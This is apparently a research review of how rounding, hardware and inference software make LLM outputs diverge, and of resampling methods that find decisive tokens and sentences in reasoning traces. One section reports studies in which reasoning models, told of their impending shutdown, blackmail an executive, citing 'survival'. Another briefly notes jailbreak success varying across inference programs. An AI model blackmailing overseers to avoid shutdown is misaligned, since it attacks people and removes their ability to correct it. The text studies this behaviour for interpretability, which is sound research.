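When this window was very small, the runs split almost immediately because the first new tokens depended heavily on the few disturbed tokens just before them. With medium-sized windows, the runs never split within the length tested. The larger amount of shared context kept the first new tokens the same, and these identical tokens then filled the window and pushed the disturbed prompt out of it. With large windows, the prompt stayed inside the window, and the runs split consistently, but later than with very small windows.

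The disturbance can persist after the prompt has left the window, because the hidden states of the new tokens also carry it. But each layer can pass it along by at most one more window length, so if the two runs keep producing identical tokens for long enough, they end up doing the same calculation.

More context therefore dilutes a disturbance but also keeps it available for longer. The test is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance, but weaker evidence that attention amplifies it, because a narrow window also puts the model in a situation it was not trained for. The exact relationship between window size and splitting varied with the amount of noise, and a second model behaved similarly.

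### How the margin decides

Du and colleagues state the exact condition for a flip. Let $z(a)$ be the score of the leading token and $z(v)$ the score of a competitor, and let $\Delta z$ be the amount by which a disturbance changes each score. Leaving exact ties aside, the model picks a different token if and only if, for some competitor $v$,

$$\Delta z(v) - \Delta z(a) > z(a) - z(v)$$

In other words, a competitor has to gain more on the leader than the gap between them.

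Suppose the two highest scores are 12.00 and 11.98, and a disturbance lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.02. The scores become 11.99 and 12.00, so the model writes the second token instead of the first. If the scores had been 12.00 and 9.00, the same disturbance would have changed them to 11.99 and 9.02, and the model would still have written the first token. Even a disturbance a hundred times as large would only have produced a tie, at 11.00 each. If a disturbance raises both scores by 5, the token stays the same in either case.

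Choosing a token therefore also removes small errors. If the top token leads by enough, both runs append the same token even though their scores differ slightly. The hidden states of earlier tokens still differ between the runs, but the new token itself adds no further difference.

Jones shows what can happen without this correction. He gave two Qwen2.5 models 96 two-digit additions, running each addition once alone and once in a batch with three others, which changes only the rounding. Under Soft Thinking, which feeds back averages instead of chosen tokens, 56 percent of the smaller model's answers changed and 55 percent of the larger model's. Under greedy decoding, none of the smaller model's answers changed and 10 of the larger model's did. At a higher temperature, however, batching changed no answers even under Soft Thinking, and the two models answered 90 and 96 of the 96 additions correctly.

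### Rounding inside a single pass

Rounding disturbs every step of every run, so it offers a large natural test of this account. It also changes how a model responds to the very smallest disturbances. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by amounts of very different sizes and compared the final hidden states, before any choice of token. They describe three regimes:

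- In the stable regime, the change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output is identical to the last digit.
- In the chaotic regime, the change is just large enough to alter how some numbers round, and rounding error then determines most of the difference in the output.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the change outweighs the rounding error, and the model responds more strongly in some directions than in others, as its Jacobian predicts.

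A computer that stored only three decimal places would behave similarly. Adding 0.0001 to 0.500 would have no effect, because the result rounds back to 0.500. Adding 0.0006 would give 0.501, a larger change than the amount added. As the amount added increased, the output would stay constant between such jumps.

Islam and colleagues found this staircase pattern in both models. Most tiny steps in the input changed nothing, and a few caused sudden jumps. They report that the models can amplify a change more than a million times, but that figure is the size of a jump divided by the size of the input step, so a modest jump gives an enormous ratio if the step is small enough. The largest drift in the final hidden state that they list is about 0.015.

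Jumps of this size can change the next token only when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. The researchers created such a near-tie by adjusting the input for "The capital of France is", then tested a fine grid of further changes no larger than 10⁻⁸. About 15 to 16 percent of neighboring grid points had different leading tokens, and these tokens were scattered across the grid with no smooth boundary between them. The near-tie was artificial, since one token normally has a clear lead after that prompt. The experiment therefore shows how erratic the leading token can be near a tie, but not how often near-ties occur in ordinary text.

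### BF16 against FP16

Du and colleagues compared greedy runs in BF16 and FP16. The steps between neighboring numbers are eight times as wide in BF16 as in FP16. Across their models and benchmarks, 49 to 100 percent of outputs differed. The 100 percent figure comes from a few Qwen models whose calculations became unstable in FP16 and sometimes produced invalid numbers, so it is weak evidence about ordinary rounding. For TinyLlama, 64 and 70 percent of outputs differed on two sets of programming tasks, somewhat more than on grade-school math.

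The researchers then compared the 59 math problems on which TinyLlama's texts diverged with the 41 on which they agreed. Rounding errors were slightly smaller in the diverging group, which suggests that large errors did not cause the splits. Just before the model calculated its scores, the average distance between the BF16 and FP16 hidden states was 1.02 for the diverging problems and 1.14 for the others. The margins differed far more, averaging 0.04 for the diverging problems and 5.73 for the others. In 30 of the 59 diverging cases, the two highest scores were exactly equal in BF16 at the step where the texts split.

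The example from Yuan and colleagues in which "know" became "have" is consistent with this explanation. "Know" had a modest lead in one run, and the two words were almost exactly tied in the other. The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and by this measure the gap changed by about 0.125 between the runs. That is the distance between neighboring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. If the scores lay in that range, a single rounding step was enough to change the text.

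Du and colleagues also looked for the layer where the leading tokens in the two formats begin to differ. They applied TinyLlama's final scoring step to the hidden states at each layer to see which token scored highest there. At every layer before the last, BF16 and FP16 had the same leading token for at least 93 percent of problems. But in the second-to-last layer, the token that BF16 eventually produced was in the lead for 90 percent of the problems where the formats agreed and only 39 percent of those where they diverged. Flips thus tend to occur at steps where the token eventually produced takes the lead only in the last layer. Digits were eight times as common among the flipped tokens as their overall frequency would predict, so these flips may matter more in mathematics than in ordinary prose.

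If near-ties in the final scores cause the splits, more accurate scores at those steps should prevent some of them. Du and colleagues recalculated the scores in a 32-bit format whenever the margin fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1 percent of steps. The share of identical TinyLlama outputs on the math problems rose from 41 to 63 percent. Recalculating the scores at every step raised it only to 60 percent, and it was 44 percent when the 32-bit calculation also included the normalization step that precedes the scores. Greater accuracy can reduce agreement because it also changes the scores at steps where the two runs would have matched anyway.

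Near-ties in the final scores are not the whole explanation. In 29 of the 59 diverging cases, the margin was 0.001 or more, so the repair never took effect. The hidden states had drifted apart by then, and recalculating the scores from two different states can't make them equal. In a separate test, the researchers gave the BF16 model the stored states of all earlier tokens from the FP16 run, and its next token then matched the FP16 token in 47.5 percent of the diverging cases. The stored states of earlier tokens can therefore matter as much as the rounding at the current step.

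### Hardware and software

Changes in hardware affect a model's text much more consistently than its accuracy. Most of the BF16 texts that Yuan and colleagues collected from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 diverged between hardware setups, yet the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 percentage points. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation was 9.15 points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so getting just two or three more right or wrong moves accuracy by about 7 to 10 points.

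Response length varied even more. On AIME, the reasoning model's responses to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning traces. The reasoning model was allowed up to 32,768 tokens and the other only 2,048, which accounts for part of the gap. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens in reasoning models are often very close in probability, so rounding can change the text at more points.

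Four processors usually produced more variation in the token probabilities than two, and small batches produced more than large ones. To reduce this variation, the researchers stored the model in BF16 but did every calculation in FP32. Fewer than 3.4 percent of responses then diverged, and the method used 34 percent less memory than running entirely in FP32.

Some differences between setups have causes other than rounding. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the model, processor and greedy decoding rule the same and changed only the program that runs the model. Scores differed by up to 16.6 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5 percent of GSM8K problems with the reference program but 61.9 percent with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

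Hidden settings in Ollama caused most of this gap. It added an extra start marker to the prompt and penalized tokens that had already appeared, which can hurt reasoning that has to repeat numbers and names. Removing the marker raised accuracy by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Three other programs had neither problem and came within a quarter of a point of the reference.

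After correcting such settings, Pape and colleagues still found numerical effects. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, changing how a program stores and reuses parts of a prompt moved one score by 3.5 points, or seven questions. When candidates tied exactly, one program chose whichever the processor finished first. No single numerical feature consistently raised or lowered scores, as expected of disturbances with no preferred direction.

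The choice of program also changed how often adversarial prompts got past the same model's safety training, by up to 8.9 points. Hidden settings may explain part of that difference as well, so it isn't clear how much rounding alone affects safety.

### From one token to a long response

A very small risk at each token can add up over a long response. Suppose each token has a constant chance $p$ of flipping, independent of the others. The chance that two runs are still identical after $n$ tokens is

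$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1 percent, about 90 percent of runs are still identical after 100 tokens, 37 percent after 1,000 and 5 percent after 3,000. By this estimate, long reasoning traces would almost always diverge.

Du and colleagues tested whether longer responses diverge more often. On GSM8K, where responses averaged about 170 tokens, 41 percent of TinyLlama's outputs were identical in BF16 and FP16. On 50 harder problems from MATH-500, its responses averaged 606 tokens. If each token carried the same risk of divergence as on GSM8K, only about 4 percent of these longer responses would be identical, but 44 percent were. For Llama-3.2-3B, whose MATH-500 responses averaged 438 tokens, the same calculation predicts about 5 percent, but 30 percent were identical, compared with 31 percent on GSM8K. With only 50 problems, the MATH-500 results are uncertain by 12 to 14 points in either direction,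 which is far too little to explain the gap between the predicted and actual percentages.

The researchers conclude that divergence depends on how frequent low-margin steps are in a response, and that length alone does not determine it. The claim about frequency is less certain than the claim about length. Low-margin steps were almost twice as frequent for Llama on the harder problems, yet the share of diverging outputs hardly changed. A simple count of near-ties does not predict divergence well either, perhaps because in many of them rounding does not change which token is chosen, or because they come after the texts have already split.

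Differences between prompts could produce the same plateau. If half of all prompts carried a 1 percent risk of divergence per token and the other half a 0.01 percent risk, 56 percent of runs would still be identical after 200 tokens and 45 percent after 1,000. Nearly all the runs on the riskier prompts would have diverged early, leaving mostly those on the stable prompts. Fitting a single constant risk to the 200-token figure would give only 5 percent at 1,000 tokens. Estimating how likely a long trace is to diverge therefore requires the distribution of risk across prompts and positions, because the average risk per token can be badly misleading.

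### Repeated runs of coding agents

Small differences can spread further in an agent, a model that works in a loop with software tools. The agent might search a set of files, read the results and then decide which file to edit. A changed word can lead to a different command, whose output then enters the context and affects everything that follows.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a real problem in a software project. They tested three models with two agent programs, at temperature 0 and at each model's recommended temperature. They ran every combination ten times on each task, for 60,000 runs in total.

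The best and worst scores among ten identical repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. This gap tends to widen with more repeats, so the standard deviation, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, is a better measure of the variation. Many published comparisons use a single run, but Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, at a typical level of variation, it takes about 9 runs of each agent to reliably detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

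A model's average score can also stay stable while its results on individual tasks vary widely between attempts. With one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent in all five.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores more stable. For Qwen3-32B with one agent program, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Greedy decoding removes random sampling but not differences in rounding and batching, and tools may also respond differently from one run to the next. The study does not separate these causes, so its figures do not measure rounding error alone.

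One pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature 0 shows how a difference can spread. The task was to change how the web framework Django splits long lists into pages. Both runs wrote the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run began to "search" for the relevant code, while the other began to "check" the source. The first run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and completed the task.

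One pair of runs can't establish that the word "search" caused the failure. If each run were continued again from its own prefix, the first might recover and the second might fail. Establishing the effect would take many continuations from each version of the prefix.

Most runs split even earlier than this one. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first split was at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was at token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. The split usually fell within the first 1 percent of the run.

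Such early splits would occur even if every token were equally sensitive, so they don't show that the first tokens are especially sensitive. If the chance of a split is a constant 1.2 percent per token, the median first difference comes at about token 56, however long the run continues. In a run of 10,000 tokens, that is within the first 0.6 percent. The first difference usually comes early in a long run because even a small fraction of the run contains many tokens where a split could occur.

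The effect of temperature supports this reading. When a model samples its tokens, two runs can differ even without a near-tie. If one token has a probability of 90 percent and another has 10 percent, two independent draws will differ 18 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0 removes these differences, and doing so moved the typical split several times further into the text. The measured point where two runs first split therefore depends on both the model's sensitivity and how often the setup introduces differences.

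*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports even earlier splits in agents that write medical orders. The study tested a Qwen and a Llama model, each with nearly greedy decoding and with more random sampling. The median first-divergence index was zero, the earliest possible value, in three of these four setups and never exceeded four. Differences could still build up after an early split, so these results don't establish the paper's claim that the divergence is "immediate rather than cumulative". An early split also doesn't show that the differences matter, since the clinical content of the orders differed between repeated runs in only one of the four setups.

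A fairer measure of early sensitivity is the share of still-identical pairs that split at each stage. Du and colleagues' counts for TinyLlama on GSM8K allow a rough calculation. Of 100 pairs, 33 split within about the first 50 tokens. Of the remaining 67, 15 (22 percent) split in the next 50 tokens. Of the 52 left after that, 11 (21 percent) split later, over a stretch that could run to about 150 tokens. The risk of splitting per token therefore fell as the response went on.

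That is some evidence that responses are more sensitive early on, but prompts with many near-ties could also explain it. Responses to those prompts tend to split first and drop out of the count, which lowers the later risk of a split even if sensitivity is the same at every position. An experiment could separate these explanations by disturbing the same response at early and late positions and comparing where the continuations end.

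## Finding the tokens and sentences that decide the answer by resampling

To find the points in a response that decide its answer, researchers have the model write many continuations from each of a series of positions. They then look for changes between positions in the outcome distribution, which is the share of continuations that reach each answer.

### Every likely alternative at every token

Forking Paths Analysis, which Bigelow and colleagues introduced in December 2024, starts from one response written with greedy decoding, called the base path. At each position, the researchers list up to ten tokens that had a probability of at least 5 percent. For each token, they keep the earlier text unchanged, add the token, and have the model write 30 continuations. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.

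Let $o_{t,w}(a)$ be the share of continuations that end in answer $a$ when token $w$ stands at position $t$. Averaging over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, gives the outcome distribution for the position itself:

$$o_t(a) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}(a)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the prefix, $o_t$ is the distribution over the response's outcomes before the model chooses token $t$, and $o_{t,w}$ is that distribution after the model writes $w$ as token $t$.

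The formula in the 2024 paper also weights each continuation by its probability. This is correct when summing over every possible continuation, but sampled continuations already appear in proportion to their probability, so the weighting counts that probability twice. If two 100-token continuations have average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.4 per token, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second. If the published figures used this weighting, they are effectively based on far fewer than 30 continuations per token.

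### Change points and survival

Change-point detection looks for sudden shifts in $o_t$ along the base path. Bigelow and colleagues first reduce each distribution to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the response:

$$y_t = \sqrt{\sum_a \big(o_t(a) - o_0(a)\big)^2}$$

A statistical model then divides this series into straight segments and estimates how probable a break is at each token. A response counts as having a change point if having at least one break is more than nine times as probable as having none. Using one number per token hides some shifts. For example, if a response starts with answers A and B equally likely, becomes certain to end in A, and later becomes certain to end in B, $y_t$ is 0.71 both before and after the switch from A to B.

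Survival analysis covers the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. The hazard at a position is the total probability of the alternatives that would shift the outcome distribution by more than a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$h(t) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; \mathbf{1}\big[d(o_{t,w},\, o_{t,w^*}) > \epsilon\big]$$

The base path's own token is $w^*$, and $d$ is the same distance as before. The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Survival is the chance of getting from the start to position $t$ without drawing any of these alternatives:

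$$S(t) = \prod_{t'=1}^{t} \big(1 - h(t')\big)$$

The only version of the preprint that Bigelow and colleagues posted has $1 - \prod h(t')$ instead. This is almost certainly a misprint, because that expression rises toward 1 as hazards accumulate, while the survival curves in the paper fall.

For example, suppose the base token has a probability of 0.7 and leads to answer A 90 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent of the time. An alternative token with a probability of 0.3 leads to A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent of the time. The distance between the two distributions is $\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.7^2} \approx 0.99$. This exceeds the threshold of 0.6 used for the main results, so the hazard is 0.3. If ten other positions have a hazard of 0.05 each, survival over the whole response is $0.7 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 0.42$. A sampled response would therefore include a large shift more than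 half the time. The answer would change less often, since even the alternative token sometimes leads to A.

Change-point detection measures a smaller change at the same fork. Before the model chooses the token, the share of A is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$. After the base token it is 0.9, so the jump is 21 percentage points, although the shares after the two tokens differ by 70 points. If the alternative had a probability of only 0.05, the jump would be 3.5 points and easy to miss, but the alternative would still add 0.05 to the hazard. This may be why Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of change points in a response and its survival.

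### What the method found in GPT-3.5

The original study applied both tests to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with about 30 questions for most of them:

| Task | Responses with a change point | Mean survival at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips (CoinFlip) | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of four names (LastLetter) | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice math (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
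| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings (StoryCloze) | 7% | 0.27 |

The coin-flip figures are hard to reconcile. Bigelow and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's answer to most of these questions was certain from the first token. But a survival of 0.20 means that 80 percent of sampled runs would draw a token that shifts the outcome distribution by more than 0.6. With two possible answers, a shift of that size moves at least 42 percentage points away from the base answer. The base answer could then have started with a share of at most about 66 percent, which is far from certain. The extra weighting of continuations might explain the mismatch, but the survival figures are still less trustworthy than the change points.

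Some change points are less surprising because they fall where the model states its answer. In the last-letter task, many of them fell on the final answer itself, after a long stretch in which the outcome had been uncertain. In one physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote out an expression equal to 8.9, the correct answer, but then gave its value as 9.8. At that point, the digit 9 had a probability of 54 percent and the digit 8 had 29 percent.

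More surprisingly, a punctuation mark can also change the answer. In a math problem about electricity use, GPT-3.5's most common final answer was $3,528 if it opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. Both were wrong. The correct answer, 21, was the most likely one at the start of the response but disappeared partway through.

Change points were, if anything, slightly more common at tokens that GPT-3.5 considered very likely. But writing a very likely token can't cause a large jump. The distribution before a token already averages over everything that could come next, so writing a token with a probability of 0.95 can change the share of any answer by at most 5 percentage points. The change points may be recorded one token late. In the actress example, the choice of "Mia" first affects the outcome distribution at the next token, where "Sara" may be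 almost certain. The correlation is therefore weak evidence against using the model's uncertainty about the next token as a substitute for resampling that takes less compute.

Analyzing one response took about a million sampled tokens and cost about $2. Bigelow and colleagues found similar numbers of change points when they repeated the change-point analysis with only 10 to 20 of the 30 continuations.

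### Repeats on newer models

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. They resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose traces are much longer, they resampled only at each sentence. They drew 200 continuations for each alternative, totaling 1.77 billion tokens, or about 9 million per question for each model. An AI agent carried out the research under human direction.

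With 20 continuations, the outcome distribution jumped around from token to token, but most of this variation was sampling noise. With 1,000, the distribution was flat or drifted slowly almost everywhere, with sharp changes at a few forking points. In this model, at least, most individual tokens have little effect on the answer, whereas the 2024 study described GPT-3.5 as "considerably more chaotic" than its confident answers suggest.

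The analysis of the reasoning model also shows that a fork can have little to do with reasoning. In one example, the outcome distribution changed sharply because the continuations stopped reaching an answer. This model's continuations could be at most 1,536 tokens long, and a limit like that can create a fork by itself.

Forks at punctuation also occur in newer models. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three grade-school problems in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went wrong at a comma, a period or the word "The". Each time, the continuation left out a quantity from the problem. In one case, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and never counted the child whose birthday it was. When the researchers weakened the model's general bias toward common tokens, it wrote the rarer word "invited" instead and reached the correct answer. A comma or period can thus change the answer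 by ending a clause that would have brought in a necessary fact. These three pairs of greedy runs are illustrations and don't show how often this happens.

*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) finds a similar mix of small tokens in competition mathematics. The most common branching tokens were variables, digits and operators such as "=" and "+", and on one set of problems 83 percent of the branching points came during or just after a key step. But the method selects these points by the model's confidence, so the answer doesn't necessarily change there.

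### Planning sentences and calculations

Resampling at every token takes a lot of compute because reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) worked with sentences instead. They chose ten difficult math problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. They left out sentences after the commitment boundary, which they placed where more than 98 percent of continuations gave the same answer.

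For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. Comparing the two sets of answers gives a simple measure of importance. Often, however, the new sentence says the same thing as the old one, which reveals little about what the old one contributed. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the replacements with a different meaning:

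$$I(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\big]$$

$A_i$ is the final answer when the sentence stays, and $A'_i$ is the final answer when the model replaces it. The symbol $\not\approx$ means that the embeddings of the original sentence and its replacement have a cosine similarity below 0.8, the median in the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

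The filter can greatly change the result. Suppose that keeping a sentence leads to answers A and B in shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Of 100 replacements, 90 repeat its meaning and lead to the same shares, while 10 differ and lead to shares of 0.2 and 0.8. Simple importance is only 0.02 because the model would rarely have gone another way. Filtered importance measures what would have happened if it had, and is 1.36. That estimate rests on only ten continuations, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ.

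By this measure, sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step mattered most. Sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations mattered less. The ranking was the same for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems.

An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, gives a different ranking. It ranked calculations as most important, because an early plan can't affect a forced answer until the model has carried it out. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for 20, four for each base-16 digit, which counts a leading zero. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply, but answers forced at that point were still always wrong.

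Calculations may rank low partly because of the filter. Embeddings poorly separate sentences that differ only in a number, so the filter might treat a replacement that changes only the result of a calculation as having the same meaning and exclude it from the comparison.

### Removed content that comes back

If a model leaves out a planning sentence, it may write the same plan two sentences later. Resampling would then show little change in the final answer, even if the answer depends entirely on the plan. Filtering the replacement sentence doesn't solve this, because the filter doesn't check later sentences.

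Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, addressed the problem by following the content through the rest of the trace. They removed a sentence, had the model continue, and looked for the closest match to the removed sentence in the new text. If the match was close enough, they resampled again from there. The number of rounds before the content stayed away is the sentence's resilience. They then measured importance using only continuations in which nothing similar ever came back:

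$$I^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_i \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A_i)\,\big]$$

Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. They took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times. All types of sentence were about equally important under the earlier measure, but planning sentences stood out as more important once the researchers excluded continuations in which the content returned. Statements about the model's own survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Such statements may therefore be a poor guide to why a model chose blackmail, although a test based on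 text alone can't rule out a motive that the model never writes down.

The stricter measure is also biased, because it selects continuations by what happens after the change. A model that has abandoned blackmail for an unrelated reason will not write another blackmail plan. Its continuation passes the filter because the outcome changed, and the removed sentence is wrongly credited with the change. This would make planning sentences look more important than they are, especially those that practically state the final action. The bias can't easily explain the low scores for statements about survival.

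Some influences on an answer are spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first part of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. A search for sudden changes could miss this kind of influence.

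### The potential of a prefix

For problems with a known solution, the chance of reaching it is a simpler quantity than the full distribution of answers. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call this chance the potential of a prefix:

$$\mathrm{pot}(x_{<t}) = P(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x_{<t})$$

The estimated potential was the share of correct answers among 128 continuations. When the true potential is 50 percent, this estimate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

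The researchers prove that, averaged over traces that end correctly, the potential never falls from one token to the next. It is tempting to conclude that each token helps on average, but selection alone produces this result. Let $q$ be the current potential, and suppose the model writes token $w$ with probability $p_w$, after which the potential is $q_w$. Over all traces, the average next potential is $\sum_w p_w q_w = q$, so nothing changes on average. Among traces that end correctly, token $w$ appears with probability $p_w q_w / q$, and the average next potential becomes

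$$\sum_w \frac{p_w q_w}{q}\, q_w = \frac{\sum_w p_w q_w^2}{q} \;\ge\; q$$

If two tokens are equally likely and lead to potentials of 0.8 and 0.2, the average potential across all traces stays at 0.5. Among correct traces, it rises to 0.68 only because more of them took the better branch.

Individual traces were much less orderly. Bachmann and colleagues studied correct traces from six models on AIME 2024 problems that the models did not always solve. Depending on the model, the potential rose steadily in only 15 to 45 percent of traces, while 36 to 62 percent had a sharp rise and 5 to 41 percent had a sharp drop. The researchers conclude that reasoning models are more erratic than other models. Their figures support this only in part, because the potential rose steadily in 36 percent of traces from the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, compared with 15 and 17 percent for two non-reasoning Llama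 models.

Some of these jumps make sense to a human reader. In one trace from Qwen2.5-7B, the potential fell when the model tried an inequality whose bound was too loose. It rose again when the model identified the problem's symmetry and when it found the root of a cubic equation. But it also jumped at some easy arithmetic, right after the model had handled harder arithmetic without trouble. In other traces, the potential stayed near zero until the end, when the model guessed the correct answer. These late jumps occurred in up to 20 percent of correct traces, depending on the model.

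Researchers can also use the potential to test text that the model would not have written. Bachmann and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B the opening of a trace from a much stronger model. The first 20 percent of the trace was enough to raise Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy significantly, even when the trace came from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different developer.

Macar and colleagues inserted single sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives into reasoning traces that were heading for blackmail. Sentences they had written themselves or copied from other traces had little effect on the outcome. Sentences of the same kind that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. The model continued as if the sentence weren't there after 24.5 percent of handwritten sentences, but after only 11.4 percent of its own.

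The two results are compatible, because a fifth of a good solution gives the model steps it can use, while a single out-of-place sentence is easy to ignore. A long opening that the model didn't write may therefore affect the answer much more than the model's own alternatives do, even if a single such sentence may affect it less.

### Resampling or removing one step

Resampling every sentence takes a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences with 100 continuations each requires 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million generated tokens at the average trace length in *Thought Anchors* (about 4,200 tokens).

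Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a far cheaper method called AttriCoT. It removes one step $y_\tau$ from a finished trace, leaves everything else in place, and checks how much less probable each later step has become. In the basic version, the influence of $y_\tau$ on a later step $y_t$ is

$$\beta_{\tau,t} = \ell(y_t \mid \text{all earlier text}) - \ell(y_t \mid \text{earlier text without } y_\tau)$$

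where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The model only has to read the trace once for each removed step, and it generates nothing. For the 144-sentence trace, this means reading about 600,000 tokens.

Wei and colleagues argue that local attribution is also suited to explaining the particular trace that a user sees. Resampling describes what the model might have written instead. In the base-16 problem, if someone deletes sentence 13 but leaves the decimal conversion that follows it, the model can still read off the answer of 19, so the sentence may appear to have little influence. Under resampling, the model may never do the conversion. Local attribution therefore can't replace resampling for finding forks, though it can show which earlier steps a given sentence draws on.

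In the published comparison, Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT against a method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks attention to one sentence at a time, not against resampling. AttriCoT did better in nearly every comparison across four models and five datasets. But they scored the methods by removing the highest-ranked steps and measuring the drop in log-probability, which is very close to what AttriCoT calculates.

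Bogdan and colleagues compared their attention-blocking method with resampling on how strongly each sentence affected later ones. The average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement comes from sampling noise, and some arises because resampling also captures indirect effects. Still, with a correlation this low, we can't assume that a ranking from attention blocking, which takes less compute, will match one from resampling.

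### Alternatives, thresholds and sample size

The results of all these methods depend on choices that have little to do with the model, such as which alternatives to include. Forking Paths Analysis leaves out tokens with a probability below 5 percent, but their combined effect can be large. If 20 positions each had one answer-reversing token with a probability of 4 percent, survival would be $0.96^{20} \approx 0.44$, yet the analysis would give 1. Survival also tends to fall as responses get longer, so it is a poor basis for comparing tasks with short answers to tasks with long ones.

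The distance threshold determines how large a shift must be to count as a fork. In *Forking Fast*, 35 questions had forks at a threshold of 0.15 in total variation distance, but only 21 did at 0.20. The choice of distance measure also matters, particularly for open-ended questions. Suppose one token leads to ten answers with a share of 0.1 each, and another leads to ten completely different answers with the same shares. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum. The distance measure in the 2024 study would give 0.45, which is below that study's threshold of 0.6, so the shift would not count as a fork even though every answer changes.

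The threshold has to suit the sample size. If two tokens each lead to answers A and B with equal probability, there is no fork, but chance alone can still push the measured distance above 0.6. This happens in about 0.1 percent of comparisons with 30 plain counts per token, and in about 11 percent with 5. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 while keeping 30 counts raises the false alarm rate to about 25 percent. At that rate, if harmless alternatives have a combined probability of 0.2 at each of 100 positions, false alarms alone would reduce survival to under 1 percent.

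Bigelow and colleagues confirmed in *Forking Fast* that the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected of independent samples, so halving it takes four times as many. They also developed a way to share information between neighboring positions, which first looks for forking points and then averages the counts between them. When they resampled every fourth token, 30 continuations with this method were about as accurate as 100 without it. For the largest forks, however, the method was slightly worse than using the raw counts.

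Another way to save computation is to spread samples over many traces. Macar and colleagues did this to study how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, generating 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampling only once from each sentence. They then averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. This shows which kinds of statement tend to change the decision, such as calling a candidate overqualified, but it can't locate the turning point in any one trace.

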